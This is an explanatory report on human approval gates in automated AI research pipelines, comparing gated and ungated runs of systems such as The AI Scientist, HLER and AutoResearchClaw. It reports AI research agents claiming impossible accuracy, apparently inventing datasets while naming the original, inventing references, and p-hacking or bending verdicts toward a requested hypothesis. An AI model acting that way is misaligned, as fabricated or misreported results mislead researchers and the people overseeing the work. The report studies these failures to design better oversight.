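# Staged Decision Gates in Automated Research Pipelines

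## What a decision gate is and where it sits in automated research

A staged decision gate is a fixed point in a research process where work stops until a person decides whether it should continue. Drug companies and engineering organisations used such gates between project stages long before computers could do research. Gates now also appear in automated research, where AI agents carry out whole studies. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as code execution. The studies are usually organised as a pipeline, in which each stage passes its output to the next.

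Speed is one reason for the interest in gates. The AI Scientist, a pipeline that the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university partners, can turn a general topic into a formally passable machine-learning paper within 15 hours. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jeff Clune, one of its developers, put the cost at around $140. At that pace, an early coding error can end up in a finished manuscript before anyone has looked at it. A gate lets a person decide along the way whether to continue the work, stop it, or send it back for changes. Gates also take time, and the person can decide wrongly.

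### Four gates in one project

Suppose a team wants a classifier that finds tumours in lung scans and works at hospitals whose scans were not in its training data. The team gives the problem to a pipeline with seven steps: idea, plan, code, run, analysis, write-up and use.

The problem-choice gate comes after the agent has proposed some approaches and before it develops any of them into a plan. A person decides which proposal, if any, the pipeline should pursue, with only a short description, the results of a literature search and perhaps a rough cost estimate to go on. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a research platform, BLAZE, that splits this decision in two. A person judges relevance, feasibility and scope at topic approval, and novelty, evidence and expected contribution at idea approval. Stopping a project at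 this gate wastes almost no work. A poor choice that gets through is harder to correct than it seems, because reviewers at later gates tend to check how well the work answers the question and seldom reconsider whether the question was worth asking.

The experiment-launch gate comes after the agent writes the code and before it runs the experiment. A person reviews the plan, the code and the test for success, then decides whether the agent may use the computing budget and access the data. BLAZE has a checkpoint here for computational cost, data sensitivity and resource use. In the lung-scan project, a run can irreversibly send patient data to an outside service or use up the test set. Once the agent has adjusted its method against the scans from the unseen hospital, those scans no longer measure how well the classifier works on unseen data.

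After the analysis comes the interpretation gate, where a person decides what the results support before the agent writes them up. The agent's own summary is poor evidence for that decision. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two research systems. One, an updated version of The AI Scientist, reported 95 and sometimes 100 percent accuracy on a task where such scores were impossible because the researchers had deliberately added noise to the data. Both systems also seem at times to have invented a dataset, analyzed it and named the original dataset in the final report. Someone who read only the report would have seen little sign of these problems beyond a suspiciously good score, so Shah proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and the code.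 An error that passes this gate becomes a claim in a manuscript, and if the pipeline uses its findings to generate new ideas, the error carries over into later projects.

The adoption gate comes before anyone acts on a result by publishing it, building on it, or putting it into a product or a model. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which presents a pipeline for machine-learning theory, includes a checklist for the human owner of a manuscript. Before submission, the owner should confirm that somebody has independently rerun at least one key experiment, spot-check the citations (including for retractions), and have at least one expert in the field read the text. Of the four gates, this one has the best evidence available, but its consequences are the hardest to reverse. Authors can retract a paper, but other groups may already have built on it, and a hospital that withdraws a faulty classifier can't undo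 the diagnoses already made with it.

### The parts of a gate

A decision gate needs a decision-maker, a set of evidence, criteria fixed beforehand, a list of possible answers, and a rule for what happens if no answer comes.

A named person should make the decision, and the approval should cover a specific version of the work. BLAZE records the decision owner, time, rationale, scope, version of the research object, and a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the files. If the agent changes the code after sign-off, the hashes no longer match, and an auditor can see that the person approved a different version.

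Criteria are set beforehand because a reviewer who has already seen a striking result can usually find a reason to accept the method that produced it. The workflow in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted social science, therefore places its gates before the statistical estimates become visible. *Paper Pilot* (2026), on a system for writing applied-science manuscripts, takes a related approach with "no-pass criteria", which state the conditions under which the work may not proceed. It applies approval gates to scope, literature, method, evidence and claims, and then to reviewer overrides, individual sections and the final release.

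A decision gate usually needs more options than yes or no. In the economic-theory pipeline of *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a failed quality check pauses the run and produces a report that gives the reason, the severity and the stage the work should return to. The researcher can then send the work back as recommended, override the verdict with a written justification, edit the output directly, or end the run. At one pause, the researcher must choose the equilibrium concept, the rule that determines which outcomes of the economic model count as stable, before the pipeline continues. There is no default for this choice.

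The default on silence determines whether work waits or proceeds if nobody decides in time. Suppose the lung-scan agent finishes its code on a Friday evening and asks to launch a run. If the default is to wait, the machines stand idle until Monday. *Paper Pilot* works this way, since it requires human approval to progress. If the default is to proceed, the run starts after a set time unless someone objects, so the protection depends on somebody reading the request over the weekend. Teams can also continue at risk, where the agent starts the next stage while the decision is pending and discards the work if the answer is no. That saves time but suits only steps the team can undo, so it would be a bad way to handle the transfer of patient data.

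### Monitoring, advice and automatic checks

Three other forms of control resemble gates. One is monitoring, in which a person watches a run that continues unless someone interrupts it. Monitoring suits problems that can arise at any moment, such as an agent starting to read files it has no reason to read. It works as a gate only if the run halts by itself and needs a person to restart it.

Advice can change what an agent produces, but it does not control whether the agent proceeds. A researcher may comment on a draft plan, and the agent may or may not use the comment. *Paper Pilot* draws this distinction for writing agents that request feedback and research agents that permit optional intervention, neither of which has a rule about when it must stop.

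In this report, a decision gate is a stop at which a person decides. Writers on these systems often use "gate" for automatic checks too, but those stop the work without a person deciding. *ResearchLoop* (2026), which describes a control system for AI-assisted research, separates the two. Software confirms that files exist, that their contents match and that their fingerprints are correct. People decide on changes of research direction, how far a claim reaches, how to resolve a blocked task and final approval. The two kinds of control work well together. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) gives an example from the neuroimaging platform Brain Researcher. Software blocks an analysis plan that lacks a record of how the data are divided into test groups, but only issues a warning if the plan leaves a preprocessing choice open. The researcher then approves, modifies or rejects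 the plan. In another mode, a critic program makes the decision at this "commitment gate" under a policy set in advance.

Some systems pause for human review only when their uncertainty is high. The pipeline in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) can stop when its uncertainty passes a learned threshold, and it stops less often at stages where the researcher has usually approved its work. These pauses leave the researcher less to review, but they don't come at fixed points, and a mistake would go unreviewed if uncertainty was low and the researcher had usually approved that stage.

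### Wrong go and wrong stop

A decider can err with either a wrong go, which lets a flawed project or result continue, or a wrong stop, which ends a project that would have succeeded.

Suppose 100 projects reach the same gate, of which 20 would succeed and 80 have a fatal flaw. A lenient decider passes 18 of the good projects and 24 of the flawed ones, making 2 wrong stops and 24 wrong goes. A strict decider with the same evidence passes 12 good projects and 4 flawed ones, making 8 wrong stops and 4 wrong goes. Of the projects that pass, 18 of 42 are sound under the lenient decider and 12 of 16 under the strict one.

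The strict gate looks better on that count, but which gate is better overall depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose continuing a flawed project does 1 unit of harm. If losing a good project does 2 units, the total harm is 20 under the strict gate and 28 under the lenient one. If losing a good project does 5 units, the totals are 44 and 34. The two gates break even when losing a good project does a little over 3 units of harm. A team might thus reasonably be lenient at problem choice, where later gates can still catch a bad project, and strict at adoption, where wrongly approving the lung-scan project would affect patients.

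### The AI Scientist: a run without gates

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., Nature, 2026) describes a pipeline that has no gates inside a run. The system generates ideas, discards those too close to existing literature, writes and runs code, plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it. In the version used for the main test, people supplied only a broad theme, taken from a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

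The experiments go through four stages, and automatic criteria end each one. The preliminary investigation ends when a basic prototype runs successfully. Tuning ends when the training curves level off and the code has worked on at least two datasets. The main experiments and the ablation studies, which remove or vary components to see what each contributes, continue until the computing budget runs out. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising result as the starting point for the next. The design leaves none of these decisions to a person, although a person could make any of them.

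People on the team filtered for the most promising outputs at each stage, according to the Nature article. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes a smaller role, saying that the humans "merely" gave the broad topic and picked three papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a version of the Nature article with its full supplement, sets out the procedure. Reviewers on the team first checked whether an idea fitted the workshop's call for papers and was within reach of current language models. They then dropped experiments whose code failed or did not faithfully test the hypothesis. Last, they inspected the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures and excess length.

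| Paper submitted | Ideas to choose from | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise calibration | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The developers point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many weaker ones and at a greater total cost. That is true of the papers' text, which nobody edited, but the success rate at the workshop also depended on the team, which chose 3 of 37 write-ups. The team's choice of one idea from a pool comes close to a problem-choice gate, since it determined where further computing time went. But the pipeline could have continued without that choice, and the team only kept or dropped ideas without changing them. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, accordingly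 puts The AI Scientist at the third of its five levels of autonomy, where AI executes the work and people keep the authority to verify and accept it.

The three manuscripts were among 43 papers submitted to the workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which. One paper, on compositional regularization, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, against 32 percent for the main conference, so three typical submissions would on average have yielded two acceptances. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could match the system's one acceptance in three at such a venue. Three papers are too few to judge much about the system's average quality.

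The team made the adoption decision before any scores came in. It agreed with the conference leadership and the organisers to withdraw every AI-generated paper after review, whatever the outcome, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had standards for disclosing and judging such work. The organisers thought the successful paper would very likely have been accepted, but Sakana AI notes that they never carried out the final review stage, at which they could still have rejected it.

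By the workshop's standard, two of the team's three selections were wrong goes. Nobody can count the wrong stops, because no outside reviewer saw the 34 write-ups the team discarded. Gates generally have this problem, because the flaws in a project that continues often show up later, while a good project that was stopped leaves no result to compare.

Some figures on both errors exist for the last step of the pipeline, the Automated Reviewer, a language model that reads a finished manuscript and returns accept or reject. The developers compared its verdicts with ICLR's decisions on papers from 2017 to 2024. It accepted 45 percent of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17 percent of those that ICLR had accepted. Human committees showed the opposite pattern in 2021, when NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two independent committees. Of the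 206 papers that the first committee accepted, the second rejected 107, or 52 percent. Of the 558 that the first rejected, the second accepted 96, or 17 percent.

Yamada and colleagues also changed the model's instructions. When told to reject if uncertain, the model made fewer wrong goes (18 percent instead of 45) but more wrong stops (41 percent instead of 15). When told to accept if uncertain, it made no wrong stops but 88 percent wrong goes. Combining five reviews lowered both rates slightly, to 42 and 9 percent, but within the margins of error. With the prompt for a top conference, the Automated Reviewer placed all three workshop submissions below the acceptance threshold. With a prompt adjusted for a workshop, it placed one above, the same paper that the human reviewers favoured. All these rates measure agreement with a conference's decisions, which don't establish that a paper's findings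 are true. The NeurIPS experiment showed that two competent committees often disagree about the same paper.

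## HLER: three human gates in automated economics research

The AI Scientist was not tested against a gated version. Economists have since compared gated and ungated runs of HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a pipeline that turns a dataset, usually a large survey, into an economics paper. Zhu and Wang (2026) introduced a version with two human gates in *HLER* in March. By June, they and Weilong Zhang of the University of Cambridge had added a third gate and completed a 280-run experiment, with gates in some runs and not in others. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, their Cambridge working paper in economics, reports that 16 percent of runs failed with the full system and 72 percent without it. The gates explain only part of that difference, and the team's way of counting failures makes the gated system look better than it was.

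### Eight agent roles and three gates

HLER divides a study among eight agent roles: data audit, data profiling, question generation, data construction, identification assessment, estimation, drafting and review. The audit agent lists the variables in the dataset, the profiling agent summarises them, and the question agent proposes questions the data could answer. A coordinating program passes the work from one agent to the next and records every candidate question, model and file.

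Some of these agents use a language model to propose questions, criticise the method, interpret the results and write the draft. Others use fixed scripts to build the dataset and run the regressions, so another researcher can rerun the scripts on the same inputs and get the same numbers.

People decide at three points in HLER. At the question gate, a researcher picks one of the proposed questions or asks for a new batch. At the identification gate, the researcher reviews the plan for answering the question. At the publication gate, the researcher decides whether the finished paper is credible enough to release. In the lung-scan project's terms, the question gate is a problem-choice gate, the identification gate comes roughly where the experiment-launch gate would, and the publication gate combines interpretation with adoption.

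An identification strategy is a plan for telling cause from association in non-experimental data. For example, people with health insurance may visit doctors more often because they are insured, or because people who expect to fall ill are more likely to sign up. A simple comparison of people with and without insurance can't separate these explanations. One common strategy, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed after a policy that reached only one of them. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the policy started.

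The identification gate was new in June. In the March tests, the system's automated reviewer scored first drafts lowest on identification, with an average of 4.1 out of 10, which revision raised to 5.5. The novelty score rose only from 5.2 to 5.5 over the same revisions. The reviewer ran on the same language model that wrote the drafts, so these scores are weak evidence of quality, but they fit the idea that later stages seldom fix an uninteresting question.

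### A health insurance study stopped at the last gate

In one run, the system proposed to study whether China's New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme, a health insurance programme for rural residents, affected inflammation. The outcome was C-reactive protein, a blood protein that rises with inflammation. The plan compared rural and urban residents around the scheme's rollout in 2006. The proposal passed the question gate because the topic mattered and a blood test is an objective measure.

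At the identification stage, fixed code checked for parallel trends and found that the two groups had diverged before the scheme began, by far more than chance would explain (t = −4, p < 0.001). The language-model reviewers didn't treat this as fatal. Early drafts understated the problem and presented analyses of restricted samples as possible fixes. Over several rounds of review, the flaw went from a diagnostic concern to a reason not to publish. At the publication gate, the researcher in charge refused approval because the estimates could not support a causal claim.

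The refusal was sound but late. The failed check was already available at the identification stage, where a gate is meant to catch such problems. The team doesn't explain what the person at that gate decided or why the study continued. The delay cost little here, since a whole run uses about a dollar's worth of model calls, but it would matter much more in a field where the next stage is a clinical trial.

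### Gates as enforced pre-registration

The team likens its gates to pre-registration, in which researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see any results. In HLER, the researcher chooses the question before any estimates exist and approves the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. Pre-registration is usually voluntary, but HLER builds the commitment into the order of the stages, so avoiding it takes effort.

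An experiment by Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, shows why such a commitment could matter. They gave four leading models simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test at the usual threshold would find a significant effect about 5 percent of the time, but the agents reported significant effects in 54 to 98 percent of runs. Some agents tried to correct for having run several analyses, but their results were still invalid because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

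*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a much weaker effect. Two agents were told to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best matched a given hypothesis. The share of their estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped fully. For the first agent, the instruction mainly changed its final verdict. That distortion enters after the estimates, so a gate placed before them can't catch it, but the person at the publication gate could by comparing the verdict with the numbers.

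HLER's version of pre-registration also has gaps. The researcher hasn't seen an estimate when the question agent proposes questions, but the agent works from a data profile that, in the March design, includes correlations between pairs of variables. If a correlation prompts a question and the pipeline then tests that question on the same data, a significant result is weaker evidence than it looks.

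The plan can also change after the pipeline has produced estimates. In a March run on rural women's jobs in China, the automated reviewer read the first draft and recommended event-study specifications, which track an outcome before and after a change. The pipeline then ran more analyses over three rounds of revision. The June version keeps the rounds of review, but the team describes no rule that sends a changed analysis back to the identification gate.

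The design also doesn't stop a researcher from running the pipeline repeatedly. Zhu and Wang warn that generating many questions and reporting only the one with a significant result would be automated p-hacking. HLER logs the questions it didn't pursue, which would let an outsider spot this, but Zhu and Wang acknowledge that logging does not solve the problem.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction applied after the analysis is complete. They reset the agent and rerun it on subsamples of the data. If the agent chooses the same analysis more often when it looks significant, its choice depended on the results, and they use the ratio to correct the reported p-value. In simulations, this lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5 percent. However, the method assumes that no person changes the instructions in response to the data. A researcher who asks for a new batch of questions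 after seeing HLER's diagnostics violates that assumption, and the researcher's decision can't be rerun the way the agent's can.

### The main experiment

The main experiment consisted of 200 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. Half used the full HLER system. The other half, the baseline, used the same prompts for the reasoning agents, but the model wrote its own code for the data work and statistics, and there were no gates between stages. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets. Three were modern health surveys: UK Biobank, the China Health and Nutrition Survey (CHNS) and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS). The fourth consisted of population registers from Liaoning in Qing-dynasty China.

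Three economists or quantitative social scientists judged every run on whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the results. A majority vote decided each criterion. The reviewers agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.67. The team fixed the protocol and the main hypotheses before collecting data.

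The reviewers were not told which version had produced a run, but they may sometimes have been able to guess. They evaluated gate decisions as well as papers, and only the gated version could produce a record that ended in a refusal.

| Dataset | Failed runs, full HLER (of 25) | Failed runs, baseline (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 3 | 16 |
| CHNS | 4 | 18 |
| CHARLS | 5 | 16 |
| Qing-dynasty registers | 4 | 22 |
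| All | 16 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The team had predicted that HLER would help most on data unfamiliar to the language model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the model's training data contained, so the team used the number of search results in PubMed, a database of medical literature, as a rough measure of familiarity. As predicted, the gap between the versions was largest for the Qing registers, which had 2 results. But it was smallest for CHARLS, which had 5,175 results and should have been less familiar than CHNS or UK Biobank, which had 18,601. With 25 runs per cell, the pattern is only suggestive.

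| Main fault in failed runs | Full HLER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Question the data could not answer | 4 | 17 |
| Data processing or execution | 1 | 1 |
| Identification | 5 | 15 |
| Invented references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Interpretation that did not match the results | 3 | 18 |

The share of runs with a feasible question rose from 37 percent in the baseline to 83 percent with HLER, but it is unclear how much of that rise came from the question gate. In March, Zhu and Wang had achieved a similar rise, from 41 to 87 percent of proposed questions, just by giving the model an inventory and profile of the data before it wrote questions. The June baseline and HLER shared their question-writing prompts, so the baseline should have benefited too, and its 37 percent looks oddly low. If the baseline ran without the inventory, the two versions differed in more than gates and code.

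### How much of the drop the gates explain

The main experiment changed the gates and the code at the same time. To separate their effects, the team ran an ablation with 80 more runs on CHNS and CHARLS, 20 for each combination.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed (20%) | 7 of 20 failed (35%) |
| Model-written code | 9 of 20 failed (45%) | 14 of 20 failed (70%) |

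Gates lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points in a pipeline that already had fixed code and by 25 in one that didn't. The two features together lowered it by 50 points, so gates account for 30 to 50 percent of the drop, depending on which feature is added first. Averaged over both orders, gates contributed 20 points and fixed code 30.

With only 20 runs per cell, these estimates are very uncertain. With fixed code, the gates made a difference of three runs. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a 12-point rise in failures to a 42-point fall, and Fisher's exact test, which the team used for its main comparison, gives p = 0.48. Without fixed code, the interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 55-point fall (p = 0.20). Pooling the two halves gives the gates an effect of 20 points, with an interval from about 0 to 40. The interval for fixed code is 10 to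 50. Only the combined effect of gates and fixed code, 50 points (interval 23 to 77), is clear at this sample size.

In the ablation, removing both the gates and the fixed code raised failures by 50 points, more than the two separate removals added together (15 plus 25). Gates therefore helped less when fixed code was present, which suggests that the two features overlap: fixed code prevents some errors that a person at a gate would otherwise have caught. The team instead tentatively reads the result as a sign that the features reinforce each other, but calls this reading exploratory. The runs are too few to settle the matter.

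It is also unclear how fixed code helps. Replacing it with model-written code raised failures by 25 to 35 points in the ablation, but reviewers in the main experiment named data processing or execution as the main fault in only one baseline run. They labelled each failed run only by its most consequential fault, so coding errors may have caused some of the failures they labelled as misinterpretation or invented facts.

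### Runs refused at a gate

The study of rural health insurance did not count as a failure. Under the team's rule, a run fails only if the output that a person approved or the pipeline advanced has a critical defect. A refusal because of a design flaw counts as successful containment.

Counting refused runs as non-failures is reasonable because a gate exists to stop bad work, but a gate that refused every run would then have a failure rate of zero. Refusing 78 of the 100 baseline runs at random would cut the baseline's failure rate on this measure from 72 percent to about 16 percent, although about 72 percent of the approved papers would still be flawed.

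The results suggest that HLER's gates stopped many runs. Of the 100 gated runs, 35 did not meet the identification criterion, 17 did not meet feasibility and 22 did not meet consistency, but only 16 counted as failures. Reviewers therefore rejected the identification strategy in at least 19 runs that were not counted as failures. The baseline has no such gap, with 71 runs that did not meet consistency, its worst criterion, and 72 that counted as failures. The obvious explanation for the 19 runs is that the gates stopped them, but the team doesn't report how many runs were stopped, or at which gate.

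Some of the 19 may have another explanation. In a CHARLS run, the system studied whether insurance for urban employees led older people to use more outpatient care. People tended to move into this insurance around retirement, and poor health can itself prompt retirement, so the data couldn't show which caused which. Early drafts claimed that insurance increased the use of care, but the final draft described only an association. A reviewer could judge such a paper's identification strategy not credible and still find no critical defect in its claims.

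The standard measures for machine learning systems that can decline to answer are coverage, the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, one without warning. Because a system can lower this risk by rejecting more cases, researchers set a minimum coverage, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning by language models, reports error rates at 80 and 90 percent coverage.

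HLER's 16 percent is the number of failures among accepted runs divided by all 100 runs, including those the gates refused. Selective risk is the failure rate among accepted runs only, which would be 20 percent if the gates refused 19 runs and 27 percent if they refused 40.

The number of sound studies gives a fairer comparison. In the baseline, 28 runs had no critical failure. With HLER, between 26 and 65 runs met all three criteria. The upper limit is 65 because 35 runs missed the criterion on identification, and the lower limit assumes that no run missed more than one. The true figure is probably closer to 65, because baseline runs that missed one criterion nearly always missed the others. HLER thus probably produced more sound studies than the baseline, perhaps twice as many. Nobody can tell how many of them a person wrongly refused, because the team's coding has no category for a wrong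 stop. If the ablation followed the same rule, refusals also account for some of the 15 to 25 points that the gates contributed there.

### Who decided at the gates

The June paper attributes the gate decisions to people throughout, and in the rural insurance study a "human PI" (principal investigator, the researcher in charge) declined to approve publication. But the methods also mention "gate-specific approval agents", which were active in HLER but not in the baseline. These agents are not among the eight roles, and the team doesn't explain what they did. They may have prepared the material and recorded a person's answer, which would fit the rest of the paper. If they gave some of the approvals themselves, the experiment was partly a test of automatic checks.

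The team also doesn't say who made the decisions at the gates, or how many people did. With three gates in each of 100 main runs and 40 ablation runs, these people faced up to 420 decisions. If a team member made them, that person knew the hypothesis and that the run belonged to the gated version. A busy researcher working on a single study might decide quite differently.

The team also did not measure how long reviewers spent at a gate, what they looked at, or whether two researchers would have reached the same decision. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ten-second approval works as well as an hour of reading, or how much human time it took to prevent one failure.

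### A formula for dividing oversight effort

The June paper does include a theoretical model of how much effort a gate deserves. At each stage of the pipeline, a researcher has one unit of oversight effort to divide. A share λ (lambda) goes to a gate for that stage, and the rest goes to general oversight of the whole workflow. The best share is

λ* = (1/ψA) · log(χ · n · ψA / ψZ)

where log is the natural logarithm and

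- n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates at that stage, such as eight possible research questions;
- χ (chi) describes how much the candidates vary in quality: when it is high they are all about equally good, and when it is low a few are far better than the rest;
- ψA (psi-A) is the productivity of effort spent at the gate;
- ψZ (psi-Z) is the productivity of effort spent on general oversight.

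The formula comes from a trade-off between general oversight and effort at the gate. In the model, the logarithm of output quality equals a constant plus ψZ(1 − λ), the benefit of general oversight, minus χ · n · e^(−ψA·λ), a "coordination burden" that grows with the number of candidates, n, and shrinks as the gate's share of effort, λ, rises. Per unit of λ, shifting effort to the gate loses ψZ of oversight benefit and cuts the burden by χ · n · ψA · e^(−ψA·λ). That cut shrinks as λ rises, and the best share is where it equals the loss.

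With χ = 2, ψA = 4 and ψZ = 2, if the agent generates ten candidates, the share of effort the researcher should put into the gate is log(40)/4, or 0.92. With one candidate, it is log(4)/4, or 0.35. With 14 or more, the formula gives more than 1, so the researcher should put all their effort into the gate.

The share is zero when χ · n · ψA is no greater than ψZ. In the example with one candidate, this happens once ψZ reaches 8. The team describes this as the case where full automation is best, but in the model the researcher still spends the whole unit of effort on general oversight, so a share of zero removes only the gate.

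Nobody has measured any of these parameters for a real pipeline. The experiment only switched gates on or off, without varying the effort spent at them, so it doesn't test the formula. The model gives every stage its own unit of effort, so it can't be used to decide how a researcher should divide a day among three gates. In the model, gates help more when the data is unfamiliar, but the recommended share of effort stays the same because familiarity drops out of the formula.

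### A follow-up with clearer roles

The same three economists divided the roles more clearly in *pAI-Econ-claude*, their July pipeline for economic theory. Its nine checking agents can diagnose problems but can't certify that the work is correct, and the researcher makes every decision about what to do next. The team decided where to put the human decisions by asking which mistakes would be hardest to reverse later, without using the formula.

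The evaluation also avoids the problem of refused runs, because both versions of the system wrote a paper for each of five tasks and the evaluators scored all ten. The evaluators were a language model and an economist who knew the team. Both preferred the gated version in four of the five tasks. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average severity of its failures was 1.16, compared with 1.58 for the ungated version.

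The gated version gained most on a task in which the team had planted a false premise, that the American candy market is a monopoly. The ungated system built its model on that premise. In the gated run, a check flagged the error before modelling began, the run paused, and the researcher confirmed a switch to a market with two competing firms.

The gated version lost on a task about education and migration in China. It replaced a detailed account of school quality, credit limits and barriers to migration with a simpler model, and the decisive errors remained even though the checks had flagged the risky assumptions. The team concludes that a gate can create confidence without removing the error that matters.

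Five tasks and two evaluators are too few to establish much. The gated version also had the advantages of more expert attention and 4.6 to 18 times as much of the team's model usage allowance. The team did not test the ungated system with the same amount of researcher time, so it is unclear whether the gates or the extra attention improved the papers.

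## AutoResearchClaw: from no human input to approval of every stage

The HLER experiments compared three human gates with none. In May 2026, Jiaqi Liu, Shi Qiu and colleagues published a wider comparison for their own pipeline, AutoResearchClaw. They tested seven schedules of human input, from none to input at all 23 stages, and had the pipeline write papers on the same ten topics under each schedule. Papers scored highest, at 7.27 out of 10, with input at six chosen points. They scored 5.19 with input at all 23 stages, 5.03 with three gates and 4.03 with no input.

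The team concludes that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or oversight of every step. That may well be right, but the experiment is weak evidence about gates because scripts stood in for the people and gave detailed advice as well as approval.

### From idea to paper in 23 stages

AutoResearchClaw turns a research idea into a paper with its code and results. Each stage has a written contract that specifies its inputs, required outputs and conditions for passing. The team settled on 23 stages by trial and error. With 12, a single language model call had to search, screen and summarise the literature at once, and the poor result harmed every later stage. With more than 30, the system put too much effort into rebuilding context for each stage.

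| Phase | Stages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 1–2 | Set a goal and split it into sub-questions |
| Literature | 3–6 | Search, collect, screen (5) and summarise papers |
| Synthesis | 7–8 | Find gaps and propose hypotheses (8) |
| Design | 9–11 | Design the experiment (9), write the code, estimate the resources |
| Execution | 12–13 | Run the experiment and repair faulty code |
| Analysis | 14–15 | Interpret the results (14) and decide how to go on |
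| Writing | 16–19 | Outline, draft (17), review and revise the paper |
| Finalisation | 20–23 | Check quality (20), store lessons, export, verify citations |

Software and language-model agents do most of the checking. Three agents with opposing roles debate the hypotheses at stage 8 and the results at stage 14. In the first debate, one agent proposes bold ideas, another checks whether they are feasible and a third attacks their assumptions. If code crashes, the system reads the error, writes a fix and runs the code again. The pipeline keeps a registry of the numbers its experiments produced. At stage 17 it will not draft a paper without usable measurements, and it rejects a draft whose main sections contain numbers not in the registry.

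The pipeline has built-in stops for a person at literature screening (stage 5), experiment design (stage 9) and the final quality check (stage 20). The lung-scan project also had human gates for choosing the approach and interpreting the results, but AutoResearchClaw has no built-in stop for either. The team's six-point schedule, CoPilot, adds stops for both, at stages 8 and 14, and one for looking at the draft at stage 17.

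### Seven modes on ten topics

The topics are small machine-learning questions, such as how best to handle class imbalance, and the benchmark's experiments are meant to run on an ordinary processor in under ten minutes. In each mode, a script supplied the expert's input at the stages that mode covers. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

The table's last column, which does not come from the team, shows the number of accepted papers out of all ten topics, so a run that produced no valid paper counts as a rejection.

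| Mode | Stages with input | Interventions | Valid papers (of 10) | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted, % of valid | Accepted, of all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0 | 5 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0 | 5 |
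| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17, 20 | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0 | 3 |

CoPilot's 87.5 percent is 7 acceptable papers out of 8 valid ones. Over all ten topics, those 7 compare with 5 for Gate-Only, 5 for Step-by-Step and 2 for Full-Auto, so CoPilot still comes first, by two papers. If each invalid run gets a 1, the lowest possible score, CoPilot's mean score drops to 6.0 while Step-by-Step's stays at 5.2, and the gap between them shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8.

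Whether an invalid run is a failure depends on the purpose. Of the 13 invalid runs, 11 ended at stage 17, where the pipeline stopped because it had no usable measurements for a paper. The causes included missing software, datasets that wouldn't load and designs too ambitious for the time allowed. Stopping was the right response, as was refusing the rural insurance study in HLER. But a researcher who wants to know how many acceptable papers ten attempts will yield has to count these runs.

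Of the seven modes, Gate-Only is the closest to a strict set of decision gates. With three interventions, it produced 5 acceptable papers instead of 2, and the team recommends it to people who want to spend little time on oversight. The team also calls it the only mode in which all ten runs were valid, but its results show that all ten Step-by-Step runs were valid too.

### What early and late input repaired

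Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each cover half of CoPilot's six points, so the team can compare what each half contributes. The early half mostly made the experiments feasible. On topic T02, which the benchmark lists as a comparison of ensemble methods (ways of combining several models), the pipeline had planned 240 cells, each a combination of settings to run. The scripted expert cut the plan to 60 cells, which fitted the budget, and prescribed suitable statistical tests.

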